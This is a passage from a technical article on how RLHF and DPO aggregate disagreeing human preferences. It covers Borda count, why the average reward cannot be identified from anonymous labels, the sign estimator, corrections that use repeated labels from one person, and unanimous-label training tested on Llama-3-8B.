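The shared reward is a bigger limitation for a developer whose users want different things. Liu and colleagues allow the consistency s(z) to be negative, which they interpret as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. Types A and B rank the three responses in opposite orders. If the model could distinguish them, its best fit would give one type a positive consistency and the other a negative one, treating their disagreement about values as a mistake by one side.

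Giving each type its own reward function removes that problem, but the factor is unknown again because A's consistency and the size of A's rewards appear only as a product. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate them.

Calibration questions might help determine each user's scale. Suppose a developer assumes that types A and B care equally about getting a sum right. If A picks the correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time and B does so 82% of the time, A's log odds are about twice B's, which suggests that A chooses about twice as consistently. The developer would then halve A's fitted rewards before averaging, and y2 would still rank first. If B were the more consistent type by the same margin, halving B's rewards would put y1 first. The result depends on the assumption that both types care equally about the sum, which their choices can't confirm.

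## Borda count, the ranking that standard training follows

Every rule so far needs a separate reward for each type of user, so the developer has to know or infer which comparisons came from users of the same type. Standard training pools everyone's comparisons without this information and fits one reward function to them, or uses them to train a policy directly with DPO. Nobody chooses an aggregation rule, but the fitted reward still ranks responses that users disagree about.

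Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions it ranks them by Borda count. In an election, this voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For noisy comparisons, Shirali and colleagues define the normalised Borda count of a response y as

NBC(y) = E[ Pr(y preferred to y′) ],

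where the expectation is over alternatives y′ drawn from D, the distribution of responses to that prompt in the comparison data. The probability covers users of all types, so NBC(y) is the chance that a random user prefers y to a random alternative from the data.

The table gives these chances for the running example when all three responses are equally common in the data. (A response counts as winning half the time against itself.)

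| Response | Type A user prefers it | Type B user prefers it | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.791 | 0.257 | 0.524 |
| y2 | 0.185 | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| y3 | 0.524 | 0.413 | 0.468 |

Borda count puts y1 first, whereas the average reward puts y2 first.

### Why one fitted reward follows Borda count

Let P(y, y′) be the probability that a random user prefers y to y′. With unlimited data, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to the pooled comparisons means minimising

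L(r) = −E[ P(y, y′) · log σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ],

where y and y′ are independent draws from D. The derivative with respect to r(y) is

D(y) · E[ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) − P(y, y′) ],

where the expectation is now over y′ alone. At the minimum this is zero, so

E[ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ] = NBC(y).

The fitted reward r predicts an overall win rate of F(r(y)) for response y, where F(t) = E[ σ( t − r(y′) ) ]. This prediction equals the response's actual overall win rate, which is its Borda count. F is the same strictly increasing function for every response, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. When users disagree, however, the fitted reward can't reproduce every pairwise win rate P(y, y′). Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual overall win rates back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that a single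 Bradley-Terry model generates the choices.

DPO minimises the same loss with β · log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) in place of r(y). Borda count therefore determines the order of the ratios π(y)/π_ref(y), which measure how much training has raised or lowered each response's probability. A response that is very likely under the reference policy can remain the most likely one despite a low Borda count. Shirali and colleagues prove this result for DPO and allow any distribution D, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally common.

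The proof assumes that every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives. If a developer mostly compared y1 with weak responses and y2 with strong ones, F would differ between y1 and y2, and their order could change. The proof also assumes that the reward model can assign any reward to each response, which may not be true of a real one.

The theorem concerns the order of the fitted rewards, but their size also affects the policy's probabilities. In the running example, the fitted rewards for y1, y2 and y3 are about 0.10, 0.03 and −0.13. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, they give probabilities of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, compared with 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19 under the average reward. Type A users almost always pick y1 over y2 and type B users almost always do the reverse, so the pooled data look like the choices of people with weak preferences.

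### Well-defined without being affine

Shifting users' rewards doesn't change their choice probabilities, so the pooled data and the policy a developer trains on them are the same for every consistent reward. Standard training is therefore policy-invariant, but it isn't a weighted average of users' rewards.

This is consistent with the result about affine rules, which covers only pointwise rules. Borda count isn't pointwise, because the count for y1 also depends on how much users value y2 and y3. Shirali and colleagues note this exception and attribute the method's practical drawbacks to the same dependence.

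Borda count can also be written as a sum over types,

NBC(y) = Σ p_u · G_u( r(y; u) ), with G_u(t) = E[ σ( t − r(y′; u) ) ],

where p_u is type u's share of the population. If we add 10 to all of A's rewards, the curve G_A moves by 10 as well, so A's term stays the same. The sampled alternatives do the job that a fixed reply does for the Nash product, except that there are many of them.

Each curve rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so very high and very low rewards count for less than they do in an average. When the model gives y2 instead of y1, type A's reward falls by 5 and type B's rises by 6. But A's chance of preferring the response falls by 0.607, while B's rises by 0.573, so y1 ranks higher.

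Borda count also works when the reward scales are unknown, because it can be computed from the choice probabilities alone, without separating the size of a type's rewards from how consistently that type chooses.

The Borda ranking can change when people choose less consistently, even if their rewards stay the same. Shirali and colleagues keep the rewards of both types fixed but halve the effect of every reward gap on people's choices. The Borda counts of y1 and y2 become 0.513 and 0.523, so y2 moves into first place. A developer could therefore get a different ranking from the same users by asking them at the end of a long shift, when they may choose less consistently.

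### The ranking depends on which alternatives people see

Shirali and colleagues find that raising the share of y3 in the data from 0.02 to 0.04, while keeping y1 and y2 equally common, changes which response ranks first.

| Share of y3 in the data | Borda count of y1 | Borda count of y2 | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | y2 |
| 0.04 | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | y1 |
| 0.33 | 0.5242 | 0.5075 | y1 |

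A random user prefers y2 to y1 50.2% of the time, so y2 leads slightly when the data contain few comparisons with y3. But y1 beats y3 57.5% of the time, and y2 beats it only 52.0%. Comparisons with y3 therefore help y1 more, and y1 takes the lead once y3's share of the data passes about 3.7%. Collecting more data with the same share of y3 wouldn't change the ranking, because these are the scores with unlimited comparisons.

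The margins near the switch are tiny, so policies trained with a normal KL penalty on either side of it would be almost identical. A system that samples several responses and returns the one with the highest score would behave very differently.

In the last row, y2 loses even though it beats each of the other responses more than half the time. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select one among the known weaknesses RLHF inherits from Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. This rule selects y2 here, but detecting a 50.2% majority would take a very large panel.

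Language models make the sampling problem worse because they produce many versions of the same answer. In a dataset with 49 phrasings of y1, 49 of y2 and two of y3, adding two more phrasings of y3 moves y1 into first place, even though they add no information about what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, so near-duplicates split their weight. This correction still requires choosing a measure of the distance between two responses.

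### Mild approval and strong feelings

Shirali and colleagues also give an example about summary length. Three equally common types of user have the rewards below, and all three lengths are equally common in the data.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

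Medium-length summaries win under Borda count, although their average reward is lower than that of short or long ones. Two of the three user types prefer medium to short, and two prefer medium to long. In each comparison, those two types have a weak preference and the third has a strong opposite one, but the flattened curves remove most of that difference in strength. The effect on a trained model is modest. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, a model trained with DPO would write medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% under the average reward.

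The paper finds the same pattern in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three user types whose favourites are ten steps apart. The average reward is highest near the two outer favourites, but a policy trained with DPO prefers the middle one.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, but this is only a tendency. In the running example, the compromise, y3, comes last because A clearly prefers y1 to it and B overwhelmingly prefers y2 to it.

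Under Borda count, people who care strongly about an outcome can lose a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training on customers' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who depend on it.

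The response that 90% of people slightly prefer and 10% find offensive loses under the average but wins under Borda count, by 0.53 to 0.47. If the offended group valued it at −1,000 instead of −10, the Borda scores would barely change, since those people already reject it almost every time. This insensitivity to the strength of preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a weighted average does not prevent this.

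### How often sampling matters in survey data

Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to see whether these problems arise outside constructed examples. They treated the answers to each question as the responses, grouped people by political leaning, and left out questions with fewer than three options.

The surveys record only which answer each person chose, so the rewards have to come from a model. The paper assumes a member of group u picks option i with probability proportional to exp(r(i; u)), which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. The reward is then the logarithm of the share of the group that chose the option, plus an unknown constant. For example, an answer that 40% of a group chose has a reward log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than one that 10% chose. These rewards give the predicted probability that a member of each group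 would choose one option over another, which is enough to compute the Borda counts for any distribution of alternatives.

In answer to one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When the alternatives are equally common, Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although every group ranks it second or third. The average reward ranks "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how common each alternative is also changes Borda count's top answer.

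The paper's next step was to search, for each question, for the smallest change from equal sampling that would reverse the order of at least two options. The size of a change is its total variation distance, the share of draws that would have to move to a different option. The ranking could change for 306 of the 1,519 questions (about 20%), and the top answer could change for 136 of those. In half of the 306 cases, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough. With four options, a distance of 0.23 is like raising one option's share from 25% to 48%.

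This is a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show that 20% of rankings would change under the sampling developers use. But a language model can easily produce one kind of answer twice as often as another, and nobody designs that mix to be fair.

The estimated rewards are also rough. If 30% of Republicans gave some answer, the model assigns every Republican a 30% chance of giving it, so it represents disagreement within the party as randomness in each person's answers. According to the appendix, Borda count and the average agree on most questions, possibly because the groups answered many of them similarly.

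### What can be said for Borda count

Borda count's main advantage is that a developer can compute it from anonymous data, without a record of who made each comparison or a common unit of reward. It is a win rate, so it has a plain meaning even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The average reward has none of these advantages, and pooled comparisons don't determine it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average reward rank responses the same way if users' deviations from each response's average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fails when users disagree much more about some responses than others. In the running example, the two types' rewards differ by 8 for y2 and are equal for y3.

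Borda count's loss in average reward is also limited. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues for users whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1 and who choose with probability σ(η · gap), where η measures how consistently they choose. Without a KL penalty, the best response's average reward can be about η times that of the Borda winner when η is large, but never more than a constant times η². Any rule that uses one comparison per annotator can fall short by a factor of about η/2. These ratios depend on where zero is, so the guarantee requires all users' rewards to share the same zero, which comparisons can't reveal.

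Borda count gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. When the three responses are equally common, y1 wins, although type B users like it least. When they answer truthfully, these users pick y3 over y1 73% of the time. If they did so 90% of the time, y1's score would fall to 0.496 and their favourite, y2, would win. If they did so every time, y3 would win, and they still prefer that to y1.

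Borda count also respects unanimity. If every type values y more than z, each type is more likely to prefer y to any given alternative than to prefer z to it, so y has the higher score. But real reward models can violate unanimity, because they compute rewards from features of the response and so can't set each response's reward independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank z above y even if everybody prefers y.

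In their example, each response has two features. A majority wants more of the first feature and cares even more about the second, while a minority wants less of the first. Most comparisons are between responses that differ greatly in the first feature, so the fitted reward gives that feature a positive weight to match the majority. If one of two nearly identical responses has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, both groups prefer it, the majority because it has more of the second and the minority because it has less of the first. But the fitted reward ranks it lower because the weight on the second feature is too small. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models.

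## The average when labels carry no user identity

A developer can compute Borda count from pooled comparisons, but not the average reward. The result that made the average well-defined assumed that each comparison came with the annotator's type, so that only the shifts were missing. Without types, the data contain only the chance that a random user prefers y2 to y1:

P(y2, y1) = Σ p_u · σ( r(y2; u) − r(y1; u) ).

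Many combinations of population shares p_u and reward gaps give the same P, and all of them are now consistent with the data.

Suppose a prompt has only two responses. A quarter of users favour y2 by 4, and the rest favour y1 by about 0.67. The table compares this population with two others.

| Population | Chance that a random user picks y2 | Average gap in favour of y2 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter favour y2 by 4, the rest favour y1 by 0.67 | 50% | 0.5 |
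| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| A quarter favour y1 by 4, the rest favour y2 by 0.67 | 50% | −0.5 |

The average reward is higher for y2 in the first population and for y1 in its mirror image, although the two populations produce identical data. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimal probability of y2 is 0.62 in the first population and 0.38 in the mirror image. So the average is neither ranking-invariant nor policy-invariant on anonymous data.

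The problem arises because σ is curved. A gap of 4 is six times as large as a gap of 0.67, but it moves a user's choice probability only three times as far from 50%. As Halpern and colleagues explain, pooled choices reliably identify the response with the highest average reward only if σ is a straight line, because averaging the probabilities is then the same as averaging the gaps. But a straight line eventually goes below 0 or above 1, so it could only describe users whose gaps are limited.

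Labels without user identity may not determine the size of the average reward gap, even when they determine which response has the higher average reward. Suppose two equally common types of user together pick y1 two thirds of the time. If both types pick y1 at that rate, the average gap is 0.69. If one type picks y1 96.7% of the time and the other 36.7%, the average gap is 1.41. The optimal probability of y1 is 0.67 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

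### A proof that shrinks the group that cares

Shirali and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 5.1. If there are at least two responses and two user types, and σ is continuous, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without information about annotators. This holds even in a weak sense of learning, where the algorithm, given enough comparisons, only has to output the right ranking more often than a random guess would, by some fixed margin. The number of comparisons it needs may depend on the average rewards, but not on how individual users' rewards are spread around them.

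They give three proofs. The first starts from any population, reduces the share of people who care about the responses to 1/γ, multiplies those people's rewards by γ, and makes everyone else indifferent. The average reward doesn't change. Here is the effect when the average favours y2 by 0.5.

| Share of users who care | Their gap in favour of y2 | Average gap | Chance that a random user picks y2 |
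|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 54.9% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 50.05% |

The average is the same in every row, so the same number of comparisons has to be enough in every row. But as γ grows, a dataset of that size becomes indistinguishable from coin flips. Given coin flips, the algorithm would therefore have to rank y2 first more than half the time. The same argument with an average gap of −0.5 shows that it would also have to rank y1 first more than half the time, and it cannot do both. With k responses, each of the k! possible rankings would need a probability above 1/k!, so the probabilities would sum to more than 1.

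This proof shows that no fixed amount of data is enough. It doesn't settle whether unlimited data would be enough, since a small majority picks y2 in every row. It also relies on a few users with enormous rewards, whom a developer might reasonably rule out. The mirror-image populations are a more serious obstacle because their largest gap is only 4 and no amount of anonymous data can tell them apart.

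### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

One approach is to keep the anonymous data and assume more about the users. Aouad and colleagues, who proposed the sign estimator in October 2025, assume that users' rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every user whose gap is some amount above the average gap, another user's gap is the same amount below it. This holds if users' weights on a response's features follow a normal distribution, a common assumption in economists' models of consumer choice.

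Under this assumption, the majority prefers whichever response in a pair has the higher average reward. Suppose the average gap is zero. Each user with a gap of d is then matched by a user with a gap of −d, and their choice probabilities, σ(d) and σ(−d), average to one half. Raising everyone's gap by the same amount pushes the pooled probability above one half, and lowering it pushes the probability below.

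The sign estimator selects the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices. Standard training also favors higher confidence in correct predictions, but the sign estimator only counts right and wrong predictions. If every response could have its own score, this method would be the Kemeny rule from voting theory.

The running example satisfies the assumption because the gaps of two equally common types always lie at equal distances on either side of their average. In the pooled choices, y2 beats both other responses and y1 beats y3. The sign estimator would therefore rank the responses y2, y1, y3, as the average does, whereas Borda count puts y1 first.

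The sign estimator goes wrong when a minority feels strongly. In the example about summary length, short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but 50.3% of choices favour medium. Likewise, when 90% of people slightly prefer a response that offends the other 10%, the sign estimator ranks that response higher. The choice between an average and a majority matters most in these cases, and no one can tell from anonymous data whether the symmetry assumption holds in them.

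The symmetry assumption must also hold for the differences between responses, although the paper states it for each response separately. Suppose three equally common types of user have rewards that differ from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on one response, and by 0, 1 and −1 on another. Each list is symmetric, but subtracting the second from the first gives −1, −1 and 2, which is not. If the two responses have the same average reward, a random user picks the first one 47.3% of the time rather than 50%.

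When each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weights but not their size. A developer can handle the unknown size by fixing the KL divergence instead of β. The angle between the true and estimated weights shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 "digital twins". Each twin is GPT-4o-mini prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. They recorded how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs, fitted a reward to each twin, and treated the average of these rewards as the truth. With 200,000 simulated comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator.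 The share of pairs that the estimate ranked differently from the true average fell from about 13% to under 8%.

The twins weren't selected to satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the result suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But the same language model simulates all 200 people, and two randomly chosen twins differ by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring an answer. Real users' preferences may differ more and be less symmetric.

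Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in econometrics showing that the average is also identifiable without symmetry if rewards are weighted sums of features and annotators' comparisons include some between nearly identical responses. For those comparisons, everyone's gap is small and σ is nearly linear near zero, so the pooled probability is about one half plus a quarter of the average gap. In the first population above, comparing responses that differ by a hundredth as much would give a pooled probability of 50.125%. In a sample of 160,000 comparisons, chance variation would be as large as that 0.125-percentage-point margin over 50%.

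### Two labels from the same person

A developer can also record a little more about annotators. The smallest step is to note which labels came from the same person, without knowing anything else about that person. Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO, which treats the pooled choice probability as if it were σ(m), where m is the average gap. A closer approximation is

P(y2, y1) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

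where V is the variance of users' gaps and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement moves the pooled choice towards 50%, and DPO mistakes this for a weaker average preference.

The correction needs an estimate of V. Proposition 5.2 says that anonymous data can't provide a reliable one to any method that works by minimising a sum of losses over separate comparisons, which includes most methods in practical use. Pairs of labels from the same person can. The developer trains a second model to predict the chance that one person makes both of two given choices. If q is a user's chance of picking y2 over y1, this model gives

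J1 = E[ q² ], the chance that the same person would pick y2 twice, and

J2 = E[ q(1 − q) ], the chance that they would pick y2 and then y1.

J1 and J2 sum to E[q], so the variance of q is J1 − (J1 + J2)². Dividing this variance by the squared slope of σ at m gives an estimate of V. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, as long as the second model generalises from people's answers to different questions.

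In the simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, DPO favored the middle response, while the corrected version favored the two outer ones, which have a higher average reward. Strengthening the correction beyond the theoretically recommended level brought the policy even closer to the optimal one.

The correction is only an approximation, and the two mirror-image populations show its limit. If everyone is indifferent, the same person picks y2 twice 25% of the time. In the population where a quarter of users favour y2 by 4, this happens 32.7% of the time, so a second label does reveal that users disagree. But the chance of picking y2 twice and the chance of picking y1 twice are both 32.7% in either population, so two labels per person on this pair can't show which response the average favours. A third label would, because the chance of picking y2 all three times is 26.6% in the first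 population and 21.6% in the second.

### Choices among three responses

Showing people more options at once can have the same effect. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a population when each user provides limited data, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more responses can identify it, even if the rankings are incomplete.

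To see how, suppose we add a third response that every user values exactly as much as y1. In both mirror-image populations, every pairwise choice among the three is still 50/50. Each user then picks the best of the three, choosing each response with probability proportional to exp(r), as in the analysis of the Pew surveys. Users pick y2 39.4% of the time in the first population and 37.2% of the time in its mirror image. These percentages differ because adding an option has little effect on people who strongly prefer y2 but a larger effect on those close to indifferent.

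The difference is small, and it depends on the formula for choices among three options, which is a stronger assumption than the formula for two. For example, if people treat two similar responses as one option, the percentages will be different.

For richer feedback, Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable structural conditions, having annotators pick the best of three reveals essentially everything about the mix of preferences, and that two comparisons per annotator can also be enough. Without such conditions, two comparisons aren't enough, as the mirror-image populations show.

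### A label from every type

Shirali and colleagues next consider much richer data, in which one person of every type labels each comparison and all types are equally common. Their method keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, yet under Bradley-Terry it still recovers the average reward exactly.

The reason is that a type's odds of picking y2 over y1 are exp(gap), and independent odds multiply. With N types,

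Pr(all pick y2) / Pr(all pick y1) = exp( sum of the gaps ) = exp( N · average gap ).

The developer can therefore run DPO on the unanimous comparisons alone, after multiplying the policy's implied reward gaps by N. Here are the chances of each unanimous outcome in the running example.

| Pair | Both types pick the first | Both types pick the second | Ratio | Share of comparisons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
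| y2 and y1 | 0.67% | 0.25% | e | 0.9% |
| y1 and y3 | 23.7% | 8.7% | e | 32.4% |
| y2 and y3 | 4.7% | 0.6% | e² | 5.3% |

Taking logarithms and dividing by two gives average gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which match the average rewards of 5, 4.5 and 4. But the comparison between y1 and y2, which decides the winner, produces agreement in less than 1% of attempts. Agreement becomes rarer with more types. If ten types are all indifferent between two responses, they agree about 0.2% of the time.

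Theorem 6.2 shows that if there are more than three types and choices follow Bradley-Terry, any direct loss that reliably finds the optimal policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. A direct loss trains the policy without a separate reward model and depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign.

A short argument gives the same conclusion for two types. Let a and b be the two types' odds of picking y2. Each pattern of answers pushes the policy's reward gap up or down by some amount, and at the optimal policy these pushes must cancel on average. After multiplying by a common factor, this means

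g_both · ab + g_neither + g_A · a + g_B · b = 0,

where g_both is the push when both types pick y2, g_neither when neither does, and g_A and g_B when only A or only B does. The optimal policy determines the product ab, since this depends on the average gap, but not a and b separately. The pushes must therefore cancel for every a and b with the same product. If that product is k, then b = k/a, and

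g_A · a + g_B · k/a

has to stay constant for every positive a. This is possible only if g_A and g_B are both zero. With more types, each pattern of disagreement contributes a different combination of powers, so the same reasoning applies. The theorem therefore holds for any number of types from two upwards, although the published proof covers only four or more.

### A test with simulated length preferences

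Shirali and colleagues tried the unanimous loss on Llama-3-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024. They took pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset and replaced the human labels with simulated ones. One type of simulated user prefers long conversations, another short ones and the third medium ones, where length includes both the prompt and the response. They used 160,800 pairs for training and 17,104 for testing.

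For the anonymous dataset, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. For the other dataset, all three types labelled each pair repeatedly until they agreed. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two test responses in the same order as the true average reward, averaged over five runs.

| Trained model | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels | Gain in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
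| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Policy | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The unanimous labels helped in every run. However, labelling each pair until the types agreed gave both methods the same number of training examples, so the experiment does not measure the main drawback of the unanimous loss. Even if the types had always agreed on the first attempt, the second dataset would have needed three times as many labels. With real annotators, a developer would probably have to discard most pairs or pay for many more labels.

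Simulated preferences are useful here because the true average reward is known, which it never is for real people. They can show that the loss works in a large model when its assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold in practice. Real annotators don't belong to three known types of equal size, and their choices needn't follow Bradley-Terry. Length is also a single feature that a model can measure easily. People may disagree about tone, politics or how much risk to accept, and the experiment doesn't test whether the method would find the average of preferences like those.

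### Separate rewards for types and individuals

The limit in Theorem 6.2 applies only to direct losses. If A and B disagree about a comparison, A's label still gives information about A's gap. A single policy cannot represent that gap, but a separate reward model for A can. Shirali and colleagues therefore suggest training one reward model per type, averaging their scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO. This uses every label, and each comparison needs a label from only one type. However, it requires training and storing several models, and the developer has to know each annotator's type.

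Inferring the types from each person's labels can be unreliable. Aouad and colleagues also ran the expectation-maximisation method from MaxMin-RLHF on their digital twins. With two groups, it did better than standard training. With three or five groups, it did worse than with two, perhaps because each group had less data. The sign estimator did better than this method in every case, without using information about who made each choice.

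In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fit a separate reward to each participant's choices instead of grouping participants, and only then decide how to combine the rewards. To make this feasible, they assume that every reward is a weighted sum of the same features. One of their four datasets contains 2,387 annotators' choices between language-model responses, with each response described by 15 features.

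They measure a person's welfare as the gain over choosing between the two responses at random. For a single question, this is the person's reward gap between the responses multiplied by how far the model's probability of choosing the first response exceeds one half. Adding a constant to all of a person's rewards doesn't change this gain, so rules that protect the worst off also become well-defined, with random choice as their reference point. For example, a developer can maximise average welfare while ensuring that nobody does worse than under random choice. The solution maximises a weighted average, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below that floor.

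In this framework, standard training on anonymous comparisons gives each person the same expected welfare as copying a randomly selected annotator's choice on every question, provided the questions are the same in training and in use. In both mirror-image populations, that would amount to a coin flip, and nobody would gain anything. Always choosing y2 would produce an average gain of 0.25 in the first population and an average loss of 0.25 in the second.

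In the language-model dataset, both standard training and maximising average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. A floor on welfare removed these harms but lowered the average, mostly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These results depend on how well the 15 features describe what people want, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 are enough.

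Estimating individual rewards also lets people gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who always picks the same side, even when nearly indifferent, appears to have a large reward gap and counts for more in the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer can remove this incentive by using only which response each person prefers on each question, for example by following a randomly chosen participant. But this discards the strength of preferences, which was the reason for estimating individual rewards. In the worst case, when a small group cares intensely and the majority hardly at all, following a random participant can lose almost all of the achievable average welfare. The loss was limited in the paper's four datasets, which had no such extreme conflicts.
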